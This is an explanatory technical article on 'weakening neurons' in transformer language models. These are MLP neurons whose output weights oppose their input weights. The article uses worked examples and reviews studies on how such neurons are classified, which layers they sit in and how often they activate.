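# Neurons that weaken signals in the residual stream of transformer language models

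## How a neuron can weaken a signal in the residual stream

A weakening neuron in a transformer language model detects a direction in the model's internal vector and adds roughly the opposite direction, which shrinks the detected signal. Sebastian Gerstner and Hinrich Schütze of LMU Munich introduced the name. They report that such neurons are few but have an outsize influence on the model's predictions. The subject is part of mechanistic interpretability, which uses a trained network's weights and activations to work out what the network computes.

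### The residual stream

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard design step by step. In this design, the model first looks up a vector for each token, then passes it through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector.

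The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers pass information to later layers by adding to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because every component adds its output to the stream, each logit is a sum of contributions, one per component, apart from a final rescaling.

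The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Directions in that space carry information. For example, one direction might carry the information that the text is in French. The dot product of the stream with that direction (multiply matching components, then add up) measures how strongly the information is present, and a negative value means that the stream points the other way. Individual coordinates have no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

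Real directions are messier than the French example suggests, because models represent more things than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions overlap. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a neuron's activation also contributes to several features of the computation, and which ones depends on the context. We can therefore show geometrically that a neuron shrinks a direction without knowing what that direction means to a human reader, which is usually harder to determine.

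Current models normalise a copy of the stream before each attention or MLP part, so a neuron reads the normalised copy but adds its output to the original stream. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the components and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods also multiply each component by a learned factor, which researchers can fold into the weights of the next layer to simplify the analysis.

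### Ordinary and gated neurons

An MLP neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, both as long as the residual stream. In older models it works like this:

neuron's output = f(input weights · residual stream) × output weights

The function f maps the dot product to the activation, which scales the output vector. With ReLU, f(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

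Most recent open models use a gated neuron instead. Shazeer set out the common variants in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), adapting an earlier gating layer by Dauphin and colleagues. A gated neuron has two reading vectors. The dot product of the normalised stream with the gate weights is the gate value, and the dot product with the input weights is the input value:

neuron's output = Swish(gate value) × input value × output weights

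Swish(z), which many papers call SiLU, is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This version of the layer is called SwiGLU, and replacing Swish with GELU gives GEGLU. Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses GEGLU, according to Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who built the tool *GLUScope* for inspecting such neurons. Gating systematically improves performance, but according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons remain poorly understood. Shazeer attributed the improvement to "divine benevolence". Without a settled theory of what gated neurons should do, researchers have to find out from trained models.

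Swish is close to z for large positive values and close to zero for very negative ones. In between, it dips below zero, reaching a minimum of about −0.28 at a gate value near −1.28, then rises slowly back towards zero as the gate value becomes more negative. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), which gave Swish its name, called this dip a "bump" and reported that a large percentage of the function's inputs fell between −5 and 0, where the bump lies. A gated neuron with a negative gate value therefore still contributes a small amount, with the opposite sign from when the gate value is positive.

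Many analyses have assumed that models make no use of that small amount. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, using three gated models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In every layer, they picked the neurons whose gate values had the distribution furthest from a bell curve, and set only the negative gate values to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, doubled when they did this to 2% of the neurons in Llama and Mistral, and to 5% in Qwen3. Altering only 1% made the models much worse at preferring the grammatical sentence out of two nearly identical ones. To raise perplexity by the same amount using the neurons closest to a bell curve, the researchers had to alter about 50% of all neurons in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 20% in Qwen3, and the models' grammar then stayed largely intact.

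Kong and colleagues chose their neurons by the distribution of gate values rather than by comparing input and output weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them were weakening neurons. However, the results do make it hard to justify treating a gate value of −1 as zero.

### Shrinking a direction, with numbers

In a simplified example without normalisation, the residual stream has two dimensions and the value (2, 1). A gated neuron with input weights (1, 0) reads the first component, so its input value is 2. Its output weights, (−0.1, 0), point in the opposite direction. If the gate value is 3, Swish gives about 2.86, and the activation is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.72. Multiplying the output weights by this activation gives about (−0.57, 0), and adding the result to the stream gives (1.43, 1). The neuron has removed a little over a quarter of the signal it read and left the second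 component unchanged.

If the gate value is −1 instead, Swish is −0.27 and the activation is about −0.54. The activation and the output weight are now both negative, so their product is positive. The neuron adds 0.05 to the first component, raising it to 2.05, so the same weights now strengthen the signal slightly.

| Output weights | Stream before | Gate value | Swish | Stream after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
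| (−0.1, 0) | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.86 | (1.43, 1) |
| (−0.1, 0) | (2, 1) | −1 | −0.27 | (2.05, 1) |
| (−0.1, 0) | (−2, 1) | 3 | 2.86 | (−1.43, 1) |
| (−0.5, 0) | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.86 | (−0.86, 1) |

In the third row, the input value is −2 and the activation is also negative. The neuron adds 0.57, which raises the first component from −2 to −1.43. The neuron therefore moves the component towards zero whether it starts out positive or negative. In the last row, the output weight is too large in magnitude, so the neuron overshoots zero and reverses the signal's sign. At this gate value, an output weight of about −0.35 would cancel the signal almost exactly, and a weight more negative than about −0.70 would make the reversed signal larger than the original.

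All four rows follow from one line of algebra. Take the dot product of the input weights with the stream before and after the neuron has acted, and the new input value is

old input value × (1 + Swish(gate value) × (input weights · output weights))

The dot product of the two weight vectors equals the product of their lengths times their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. When Swish is positive, a negative input-output cosine makes the factor in brackets less than 1, and the signal shrinks as long as the factor stays above −1. A strengthening neuron has a strongly positive cosine, so the factor is greater than 1 and the signal grows. If the two vectors are orthogonal, the factor is exactly 1, and the neuron writes something unrelated to its input direction. For a given gate value, the cosine determines which way the signal moves, but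 how far it moves also depends on the lengths of the vectors and on the gate.

The neuron in the example can remove any share of the signal if its gate value is large enough, because Swish has no upper limit, but it can add no more than about 3%, because Swish never falls below about −0.28. In real models, a contribution of that size may still matter when two tokens are almost equally likely.

Including normalisation changes how much the neuron weakens the signal, but the neuron still weakens it. Under RMSNorm, the neuron reads the stream divided by its root mean square and writes to the undivided stream, so the term containing Swish is also divided by the root mean square. In a stream with large components, a neuron with the same weights and gate value therefore removes a smaller fraction of the signal. Reducing one direction also lowers the stream's root mean square, so after normalisation,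 later layers receive slightly larger values in every other direction.

The gate value in the table was chosen for the example, but a model computes it from the same stream. Gate weights of (0, 3) would produce a gate value of 3 from both (2, 1) and (−2, 1), because they read only the second component. This is a conditional weakening neuron, whose gate weights are roughly orthogonal to its output weights, so a different signal controls when the shrinking happens. If the gate instead reads the same direction as the input weights, the neuron pulls the signal towards zero on one side only. For example, gate weights of (1.5, 0) also give 3 for the stream (2, 1), but they give −3 for (−2, 1). Swish is then −0.14, and the negative signal grows slightly, from −2 to about −2.03.

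### Why output weights are not negative by themselves

It is tempting to describe the neuron in the example as one with negative output weights. The description does not survive a simple change. Flip the signs of both vectors, so that the input weights are (−1, 0) and the output weights (0.1, 0). The input value is now −2, the activation is −5.72, and the output is again (−0.57, 0). For every possible stream the two versions produce the same result, because the two minus signs cancel in the product. Training could have arrived at either one. A positive or negative entry in a gated neuron's output weights therefore carries no information until one compares it with the input weights, and the input-output cosine makes that comparison, since flipping both vectors leaves it unchanged. (The freedom to rotate the stream points the same way: the sign of a single coordinate depends on the choice of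 axes.)

Reversing the sign of the gate weights, however, changes how the neuron behaves, because Swish of 3 is 2.86 while Swish of −3 is −0.14.

The symmetry does not hold for ordinary neurons either. A ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 0) and output weights (−0.1, 0) reduces a first component of 2 to 1.8 and leaves a first component of −2 unchanged. If the signs of both vectors are flipped, the neuron leaves 2 unchanged and moves −2 to −1.8. Both versions have an input-output cosine of −1 and weaken what they detect, but they act on opposite halves of the space. With GELU, the difference is slightly smaller. The original neuron reduces 2 to about 1.80, and the flipped one reduces it only to about 1.995.

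This difference matters when comparing older models with newer ones. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so the neuron can only push the stream in the direction of its output weights, and the sign of those weights has a fixed meaning. A gated neuron can push in that direction or the opposite one. Gerstner and Schütze distinguish four cases, according to whether the gate value and the input value are positive or negative. Their tool collects text examples for each case separately because a neuron can function quite differently from one case to another.

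### What "suppress" can mean

Papers on neurons use words such as "suppress", "inhibit" and "erase" for different effects. In the sense explained so far, a neuron suppresses the direction it reads. This definition doesn't involve tokens, so a weakening neuron in an early layer may shrink a direction that has little to do with any particular next word. Its effect on the prediction then depends on how later layers would have used that direction.

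Other neurons lower the logits of a particular set of tokens. They are defined by how their output weights line up with the unembedding matrix, whatever their input. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) calls these suppression neurons, though "token-suppressing neurons" is less ambiguous. A neuron can be both weakening and token-suppressing. If it reads the direction that the unembedding matrix associates with a token and writes the opposite, it lowers that token's logit whenever the stream favours the token. When the stream points away from the token, the same weakening neuron raises the logit back towards zero, whereas a token-suppressing neuron would still lower it.

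A neuron can also reduce the model's confidence without singling out any token, as entropy neurons do. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering only the top token's logit by 1 changes these to 42%, 42% and 16%, so the top two tokens are tied. Halving all three logits instead gives 51%, 31% and 19%, which keeps the order but spreads the probability more evenly. A neuron can cause this second change without reading the direction it writes to, so a low-confidence output alone doesn't show that a weakening neuron was active.

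### The memory-management hypothesis

The idea that some parts of a transformer exist to remove information goes back at least to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They argued that because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer writes its negative. Many neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions have written to the stream, and as many again have yet to read from it. The dimensions therefore resemble a computer's memory, which programs have to free after use.

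They wrote that, perhaps for this reason, they had "seen hints" that some neurons and attention heads perform a kind of "memory management", reading information in and writing out its negative. For neurons, the hint was a very negative cosine similarity between input and output weights. For attention heads, it was a matrix with large negative eigenvalues, which reverses some directions, in heads that attend mostly to the current token and so write back to the place they read from. They added that the deletion might be conditional, happening only in some contexts. Later work on gated neurons supports this qualification, at least in its terminology.

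This was weak evidence, and Elhage and colleagues did not claim otherwise. Most of their paper deals with small models that have attention layers but no MLP layers, and the remark about neurons is an aside. A neuron with the weights they described might shrink a direction to free space, but it might equally do so to correct an earlier layer's output that was too large, or to lower confidence in a next-token prediction.

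A later post on the forum LessWrong, *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, made the suggestion more testable by describing a sequence of events called "clean-up behavior". An early component writes a direction to the stream, and later components use it. Another component then clears the direction by writing its negative value, and the rest of the model reuses the freed direction. Opposing input and output weights are evidence only for the clearing. One neuron's weights can't show whether anything had written the direction beforehand or whether any component still needed it. Answering those questions requires studying the model as it runs on text.

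## What the weights show across models

Researchers can count the neurons whose input and output weights oppose each other, and see which layers contain them, without running the model on any text. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) does this for every MLP neuron in 12 gated models. The calculation takes less than a minute per model on one graphics card. It covers every neuron, whereas the scheme Gurnee and colleagues built for GPT-2 assigned a role to only 1% to 5% of neurons.

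### Six classes from three cosines

A gated neuron has three weight vectors (gate, input and output), which can be compared in three pairs. Besides the input-output cosine, the gate-output cosine measures whether the neuron writes along the direction that opens its gate. Only the absolute value of the gate-output cosine matters, because flipping the signs of both the input and output weights reverses its sign without changing the neuron's behavior.

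Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5, a cutoff they describe as relatively permissive. This gives three ranges for the input-output cosine and two for the gate-output cosine, which combine into six classes.

| Class | Input-output cosine | Gate-output cosine, ignoring sign | Effect when the gate value is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional strengthening | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | Amplifies the direction that also opens its gate |
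| Conditional strengthening | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | Amplifies one direction when another opens its gate |
| Unconditional weakening | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | Shrinks the direction that also opens its gate |
| Conditional weakening | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | Shrinks one direction when another opens its gate |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | Raises or lowers its gate direction, depending on its input value |
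| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | Writes a direction that it does not read |

The paper, a May 2025 preprint, calls the two unconditional classes "enrichment" and "depletion", and their conditional counterparts "conditional enrichment" and "conditional depletion".

The third cosine, between the gate and input weights, doesn't affect the class. Its value usually follows from the other two, but there are exceptions. Suppose the gate and input weights are perpendicular and the output weights lie halfway between them. The output weights then have a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so the neuron counts as unconditional strengthening even though it reads two unrelated directions. Gerstner and Schütze call such neurons atypical members of their class.

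A cosine of −0.5 is also far from exact opposition, since it corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. If the output vector has length 1, its component against the input direction has length 0.5, and its component perpendicular to that direction has length 0.87. A neuron at the threshold therefore writes more in other directions than it removes from the input direction. At a cosine of −0.8, the two lengths are 0.8 and 0.6.

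The cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights is rarely close to −1 or 1. Gerstner and Schütze concluded that most neurons add something related to what they read. For example, a neuron might detect a direction for Ireland and write one for Dublin. Weakening neurons, too, usually write a direction that is only partly opposite to the one they read, so "erasing" describes only part of what they write.

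Some neurons also fall very close to the boundary between categories. Neuron 10900 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B has an input-output cosine of −0.578 and a gate-output cosine of −0.499, which makes it a conditional weakening neuron. A gate-output cosine of −0.501 would make it an unconditional one. Its gate and input weights both respond when the stream does not favour the token "these", and the gate also responds to words such as "today" and "nowadays". When both respond, the neuron weakens the signal against "these" and so raises the token's score, presumably because "these days" would fit.

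Gerstner and Schütze call this pattern double checking. Two perpendicular vectors, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can both be similar to a third, such as (1, 1), with a cosine of about 0.71. A neuron that uses the first two as its gate and input weights has a clearly positive activation only when both components are positive, which covers a quarter of the plane. If both weight vectors were (1, 0), the activation would be positive on half of the plane. Perpendicular weights can therefore let a neuron detect one concept more precisely, and a "conditional" neuron doesn't necessarily depend on a condition that a human would consider separate.

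### Folding in the normalisation

The cosines also depend on how normalisation is handled. Folding it into the weights means multiplying each input and gate weight by the learned normalisation factor for that component. This gives the directions in the residual stream that the neuron responds to.

This step can reverse the sign of the cosine. For example, input weights of (1, 2) and output weights of (−1, 1) have a cosine of about 0.32. If the learned factors are 2 and 0.5, the folded input weights are (2, 1), and the cosine becomes about −0.32. A neuron that seemed to strengthen a signal slightly therefore weakens it slightly. The factors would have to be very uneven to move many neurons' cosines from above 0.5 to below −0.5, but they could easily move cosines across one of those thresholds.

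Gerstner and Schütze leave the learned factors out of the description of their method for simplicity, and they point out that some models, including OLMo, have none. Their OLMo counts therefore don't depend on whether the factors are included.

*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) does include the factors. It uses no threshold, and calls a neuron strengthening if the dot product of its folded input weights and its output weights is positive, and weakening otherwise. The paper uses the dot product rather than the cosine because the dot product determines how strongly the MLP responds to a small change in the stream. In the middle layers of ten gated models, between 53% and 91% of neurons were strengthening by this definition.

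That leaves between 9% and 47% of neurons as weakening, far more than Gerstner and Schütze found in most layers. Much of the gap comes from the definitions, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan count a neuron with a cosine of −0.02 as weakening, while Gerstner and Schütze classify it as orthogonal output. Weakening neurons are therefore rare only if the term is limited to neurons with strongly opposed weights.

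### Whether chance could produce opposed weights

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. The residual stream of OLMo-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The −0.5 threshold is therefore 32 standard deviations below zero, and it would still be 16 below with 1,024 dimensions. Random weights would practically never produce a neuron below the threshold, even in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

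Compared with this baseline, the threshold looks strict. A cosine of −0.1 in OLMo-7B is more than six standard deviations from zero, but a neuron with that value is still classed as orthogonal-output. Gerstner and Schütze plotted the neurons of that class and found many of them in clusters centred above or below zero, with no cluster around zero itself. This suggests that these neurons also strengthen or weaken what they read, but less strongly.

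However, this baseline is too easy to beat because trained weights are not random vectors. Suppose every input vector in a layer has a cosine of 0.7 with some shared direction and every output vector has a cosine of −0.7 with it. If the vectors are otherwise random, the input vector of one neuron and the output vector of another will have an average cosine of about −0.49. Close to half of the layer's neurons would be counted as weakening neurons, even though each neuron's input vector would be no more related to its own output vector than to any other neuron's.

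A better test keeps the trained vectors and shuffles which output belongs to which input. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) ran such a test in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, using ungated models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters that they had trained. They reassigned the output vectors within each layer 999 times. For each assignment, they computed a matrix that describes how the MLP's output changes when the stream changes slightly, and scored how symmetric it was. A neuron that writes along the line it reads, in either direction, makes the matrix more symmetric. In every trained model, the real assignment scored higher than all the shuffled ones, but before training it scored within their range.

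Because the symmetry score ignores sign, Oh and colleagues also compared each neuron's output vector with the direction the neuron responded to on average over a set of texts. In the 405-million-parameter models, the two pointed more than 90 degrees apart for 83.2% of neurons, compared with half before training. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, the figure was 98.5%. This opposition appeared within the first few percent of training. It did not form when the researchers trained models on the same tokens with their order removed, so something in the structure of language seems to produce it, rather than the layer's design or the training algorithm alone.

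The test used ungated models, and an angle of more than 90 degrees is a much weaker requirement than a cosine below −0.5. The results show that training links a neuron's output to its own input, which the comparison with random vectors can't establish. According to Oh and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Gerstner and co-authors makes the corresponding comparison for gated models, using the same cosine as the preprint but with mismatched pairs of input and output weights as the baseline. That paper also introduces the names "strengthening" and "weakening".

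### Which layers contain them

In all 12 models in the preprint, the median input-output cosine is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. The models are Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Yi-6B.

The agreement across these 12 models is weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would be, because the models come from six families and, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan note, Meta derived Llama-3.2-1B from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The largest model has about 9 billion parameters, so it's an open question whether the pattern holds in much larger ones.

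Gerstner and Schütze present Llama-3.2-3B as representative. About 25% of its neurons write to a direction that they also read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional strengthening neurons. The remaining classes (unconditional strengthening, proportional change and the two weakening classes) therefore make up less than about 5% of the model's neurons together. This small share is compatible with a negative median cosine in the late layers, because a negative median only requires that more than half of the neurons there have cosines below zero, however slightly.

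For OLMo-7B, the preprint gives exact counts. The table combines typical and atypical members of each class.

| Class | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share of all neurons | Atypical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional weakening | 847 | 0.2% | 604 |
| Conditional weakening | 12,483 | 3.5% | 44 |
| Unconditional strengthening | 260 | 0.1% | 236 |
| Conditional strengthening | 122,347 | 34.7% | 674 |
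| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% | 128 |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% | none |

Strengthening neurons outnumber weakening ones by about nine to one. Nearly all the neurons in both groups are conditional. Of the 847 unconditional weakening neurons, 604 are atypical, meaning their gate and input weights point in fairly different directions. Only 243 of the model's 352,256 neurons are typical unconditional weakening neurons, which read one direction with both vectors and write its opposite.

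The two kinds of weakening neuron also appear in different layers. Across the 12 models, unconditional ones occur mostly in the last few layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a new cluster of neurons close to this class appears in the final three layers (25 to 27). Conditional ones are common only in some models, especially the OLMo models, where they tend to appear in middle-to-late layers, shortly after the layers with the most conditional strengthening neurons. OLMo-1B has the clearest peak, in layer 9 of 16, where 1,418 of 8,192 neurons (17%) are of this kind.

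The first layer follows no common pattern across models. In Yi-6B, 68% of first-layer neurons are conditional strengthening neurons. This class then almost disappears, and returns in layers 11 to 17 of 32, where it makes up around 25% of each layer. The broad trend is strengthening in early layers and weakening in late ones, but that summary leaves out differences of this size.

Gerstner and Schütze suggested that the trend matches stages that other researchers had proposed for how models process text. Strengthening neurons would build up information about the things a text mentions, and weakening neurons would later remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. They presented this as a hypothesis to test with ablation experiments.

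Under the memory-management hypothesis, weakening neurons free space in the residual stream for later layers to write to. No layers follow the last one, so unconditional weakening neurons at the very end of a model must be doing something else, most likely adjusting the scores of possible next tokens. Conditional weakening neurons in the middle of the OLMo models have many layers after them and could be freeing space, although nothing in their weights confirms this.

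The output weights support this distinction. Gerstner and Schütze compared their classes with the roles that Gurnee and colleagues had defined from output weights alone. In OLMo-7B, 299 of the 847 unconditional weakening neurons (35%) were either prediction neurons, which promote a particular set of tokens, or partition neurons, which usually promote one set and lower another. Among all neurons in the model, the share was 0.7%. Only about 1% of the conditional weakening neurons had any of the roles Gurnee and colleagues defined, including both of the entropy neurons that Gerstner and Schütze identified in the model.

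Surprisingly, only one of the 410 neurons that Gerstner and Schütze labelled as token-suppressing was a weakening neuron. This figure deserves little trust, because a gated neuron's activation can have either sign. To separate prediction from suppression, they had to guess each neuron's usual sign from the cosine between its gate and input weights, and they warned that this guess was not very reliable. The finding that many unconditional weakening neurons write to token directions doesn't rely on the guess, because a neuron counts whichever sign its activation has.

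### Models without gates

Each neuron in an ungated model has only one reading vector, so the input-output cosine is enough to classify it. Gurnee and colleagues computed this cosine for GPT-2, which uses GELU, but did not interpret the results. According to Gerstner and Schütze's summary, the cosines stay roughly between −0.8 and 0.8, and the neurons with strongly negative values are mostly in the earlier layers. Gated models have a similar range of cosines, but their layer pattern is nearly the reverse.

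Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found something similar in OPT, a family of ungated ReLU models. Many neurons in the early layers respond to a particular token or short sequence of tokens, and their output partly removes the stream's information about the token that activated them. Early removal would make sense, since the stream at each position starts as a representation of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one. Gerstner and Schütze caution that the OPT study did not compare weights, so these neurons may not all be weakening neurons in the geometric sense.

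The models that Oh and colleagues trained make it harder to generalize about early layers. Among the most strongly coupled neurons, the weights were most opposed in the middle of the network, and those that amplify what they read appeared only near the two ends. As in GPT-2, though, opposed weights are common well before the last layers.

The weight comparisons suggest that gated and ungated models differ. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that most neurons in the middle layers of gated models lean towards strengthening signals, while five in six neurons in Oh and colleagues' ungated models lean towards weakening them. But the two studies measured alignment differently, and GPT-2 and OPT are older than Llama 3 or Gemma 2 and differ from them in training data as well as activation function. These comparisons alone can't establish that the gate causes the difference.

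Ungated models also differ from one another. Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed one layer's contribution from the input of the next MLP and measured how the MLP's output in that direction changed. In Pythia-160m, the MLP wrote less in that direction when the contribution was present, by 36% of the contribution's size. GPT-2 also showed a reduction, but OPT-1.3B did not. OPT models do have neurons that remove information about specific tokens, so a model can evidently contain such neurons without its MLPs reducing the previous layer's output overall.

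### What a cosine leaves open

All six classes describe what a neuron does when its gate value is positive. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, between 62% and 83% of gate values were zero or negative. At a negative gate value, a strengthening neuron slightly weakens the signal along the direction it reads, so a layer can weaken the signals passing through it even when most of its neurons are classed as strengthening.

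Two neurons that each have a cosine of −0.8 also count equally, even if one has an output weight vector ten times as long and, all else being equal, removes ten times as much of the signal.

Counting weakening neurons one at a time can also miss much of the weakening that a layer does. A neuron may write against a direction that a second neuron in the same layer reads, while the second writes against a direction that the first reads. Each could still have an input-output cosine of zero. In the middle layers of Oh and colleagues' ungated models, only about a third of the symmetry they measured came from neurons paired with themselves, and the rest came from pairs of neurons that read each other's output.

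Weights also don't show whether the direction a neuron reads is ever present in the stream. Every neuron has a cosine, even if it never activates. Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the largest OPT model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Any of these neurons could have perfectly opposed weights without ever weakening a signal. Gated neurons seldom output exactly zero, but how often their gate values are positive can also only be measured on text.

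A neuron that often weakens a signal may still have no effect on the model's prediction, because later layers may not use the direction it shrinks or another neuron may restore the signal. Testing for an effect requires changing the neuron's activation while the model runs and comparing the predictions with and without the change.

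## How often weakening neurons are active

Researchers have found that in GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo-7B, neurons that are active often tend to have opposed input and output weights, meaning that the cosine similarity between the two is negative.

### The pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues measured activation frequency over 100 million tokens and plotted it against the input-output cosine for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. These models are ungated, so activation frequency is the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Almost all the neurons that were active very often had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network (the first three layers of GPT-2 small and the first six of GPT-2 medium).

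Even if most constantly active neurons have opposed weights, most neurons with opposed weights may rarely be active. For example, 95 of 100 constantly active neurons could have opposed weights while a thousand other neurons with opposed weights hardly ever activate.

The frequently active neurons also differ from the ones that are easiest to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and called neurons universal if they activated on the same text in every model. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model met their threshold, and those usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to a particular word. A typical universal neuron is inactive on most tokens and occasionally has a large positive activation. The constantly active neurons with opposed weights had no close counterparts in the other models, so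 whatever one of them does, no single neuron in another model seems to do the same thing.

Gurnee and colleagues included the relationship in a list of results they did not fully understand, and gave no correlation coefficient. In October 2026, Oh and colleagues still described the relationship as unexplained.

### The measurement in OLMo-7B

In a gated model, the corresponding measure is how often the gate value is positive. Gerstner and Schütze measured this for every neuron in OLMo-7B while building GLUScope. They took a random sample of Dolma, the public text collection used to train OLMo, and cut each text off after 1,024 tokens. This left 45,734 texts with slightly more than 20 million tokens. Running the model on them took about five days on one graphics card.

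For each neuron, they counted how often each of the four combinations of positive and negative gate and input values occurred. The activation frequency is the total share of the two combinations with a positive gate value. They also stored average activations and the 16 most extreme examples for each combination, but these aren't needed to compute the correlation.

For each layer (11,008 neurons in OLMo-7B), the published code computes the Pearson correlation between the neurons' activation frequency and their input-output cosine. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line. Computing it within each layer matters because cosines tend to be positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. If gates also opened more often in late layers, pooling all the neurons would produce a negative correlation even if there were none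 within any layer.

Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation, so the more a neuron's output weights oppose its input weights, the more often its gate value tends to be positive. The GLUScope paper doesn't give the coefficient or compare layers, and it refers to a separate paper on weakening neurons for the finding. The activation data and code are public.

The size of the correlation matters a great deal. With 11,008 neurons, a coefficient of −0.03 would be about three standard errors from zero if we treat the neurons as independent, but the cosine would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in frequency. It would account for 25% at −0.5 and 64% at −0.8.

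Even a correlation of −0.8 would not establish how often weakening neurons are active. Conditional strengthening neurons make up about 35% of OLMo-7B and weakening neurons less than 4%, so the larger group can affect the correlation more. Suppose strengthening neurons had positive gate values on 10% of tokens and all other neurons on 30%. The correlation would be negative, but weakening neurons would be active no more often than neurons that write in unrelated directions. The average activation frequency of each class would resolve this, and the public dataset contains the counts needed to calculate it.

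The frequencies were measured on text from Dolma, which consists mainly of English text and computer code and was used to train OLMo. They could differ for other languages or for documents much longer than 1,024 tokens. The GPT-2 and Pythia results make it less likely that the relationship is specific to OLMo or Dolma. However, those models have no gates, and their frequently active neurons with opposed weights are in early layers, whereas OLMo's weakening neurons tend to be in middle and late ones. The results therefore agree on the direction of the relationship, but showing a shared cause would need separate evidence.

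### Why frequency matters for influence

A neuron that is active on most tokens has more opportunities to affect the model's predictions than one that is rarely active. Suppose one neuron is active on 90% of tokens and adds a vector of length 0.5 each time, while another is active on 1% of tokens and adds a vector of length 5 each time. For simplicity, suppose also that both add nothing on other tokens.

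| | Frequent neuron | Rare neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which it is active | 90% | 1% |
| Length of the added vector when active | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average length over all tokens | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average squared length over all tokens | 0.225 | 0.25 |

On the tokens where it activates, the rarely active neuron's contribution is ten times as large as the frequently active neuron's. The frequently active neuron still contributes nine times as much by average length, because it activates far more often. By average squared length, which gives more weight to large contributions, the rarely active neuron contributes slightly more. Because its contributions are large when they occur, the rarely active neuron could determine individual predictions while barely changing an average over a whole text.

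If weakening neurons are active more often than other neurons, removing them could change a model's average performance more than removing the same number of others, even if shrinking a signal has no special importance. An ablation experiment has to compare them with neurons that are active about equally often to separate the effect of weakening from the effect of frequent activity.

The OLMo dataset allows a more realistic version of this calculation. Within each of the four sign combinations, a neuron's activation always has the same sign, so positive and negative values can't cancel in the stored average. The average length of the vector the neuron adds is therefore the sum of the absolute values of the four averages, each weighted by its share of tokens, times the length of the output weights. Calculating this would show whether the frequent activity of weakening neurons comes with smaller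 contributions, as in the example, or with large ones.

### Silent neurons in OPT

In the early layers of the ReLU models in the OPT family, Voita and colleagues found many neurons that never activated on any of their text, alongside others that respond only to particular tokens. They call the inactive ones dead neurons.

A dead neuron has no influence on any text in the sample, but it might activate on other text. A neuron that never activates in 20 million tokens could still activate, on average, about once every ten million tokens.

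The early layers of GPT-2 contain most of its constantly active neurons with opposed weights, while many early neurons in OPT are rarely or never active. The OPT neurons that partly erase the current token each respond only to particular tokens. Weakening in early layers can evidently come from neurons that are almost always active or from neurons that activate only for specific tokens, and the input-output cosine alone doesn't distinguish them.

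### Routine clean-up

One possible explanation is the memory-management hypothesis. If components keep writing temporary information to the residual stream, the neurons that remove it would have something to remove at almost every position, so they would be active most of the time.

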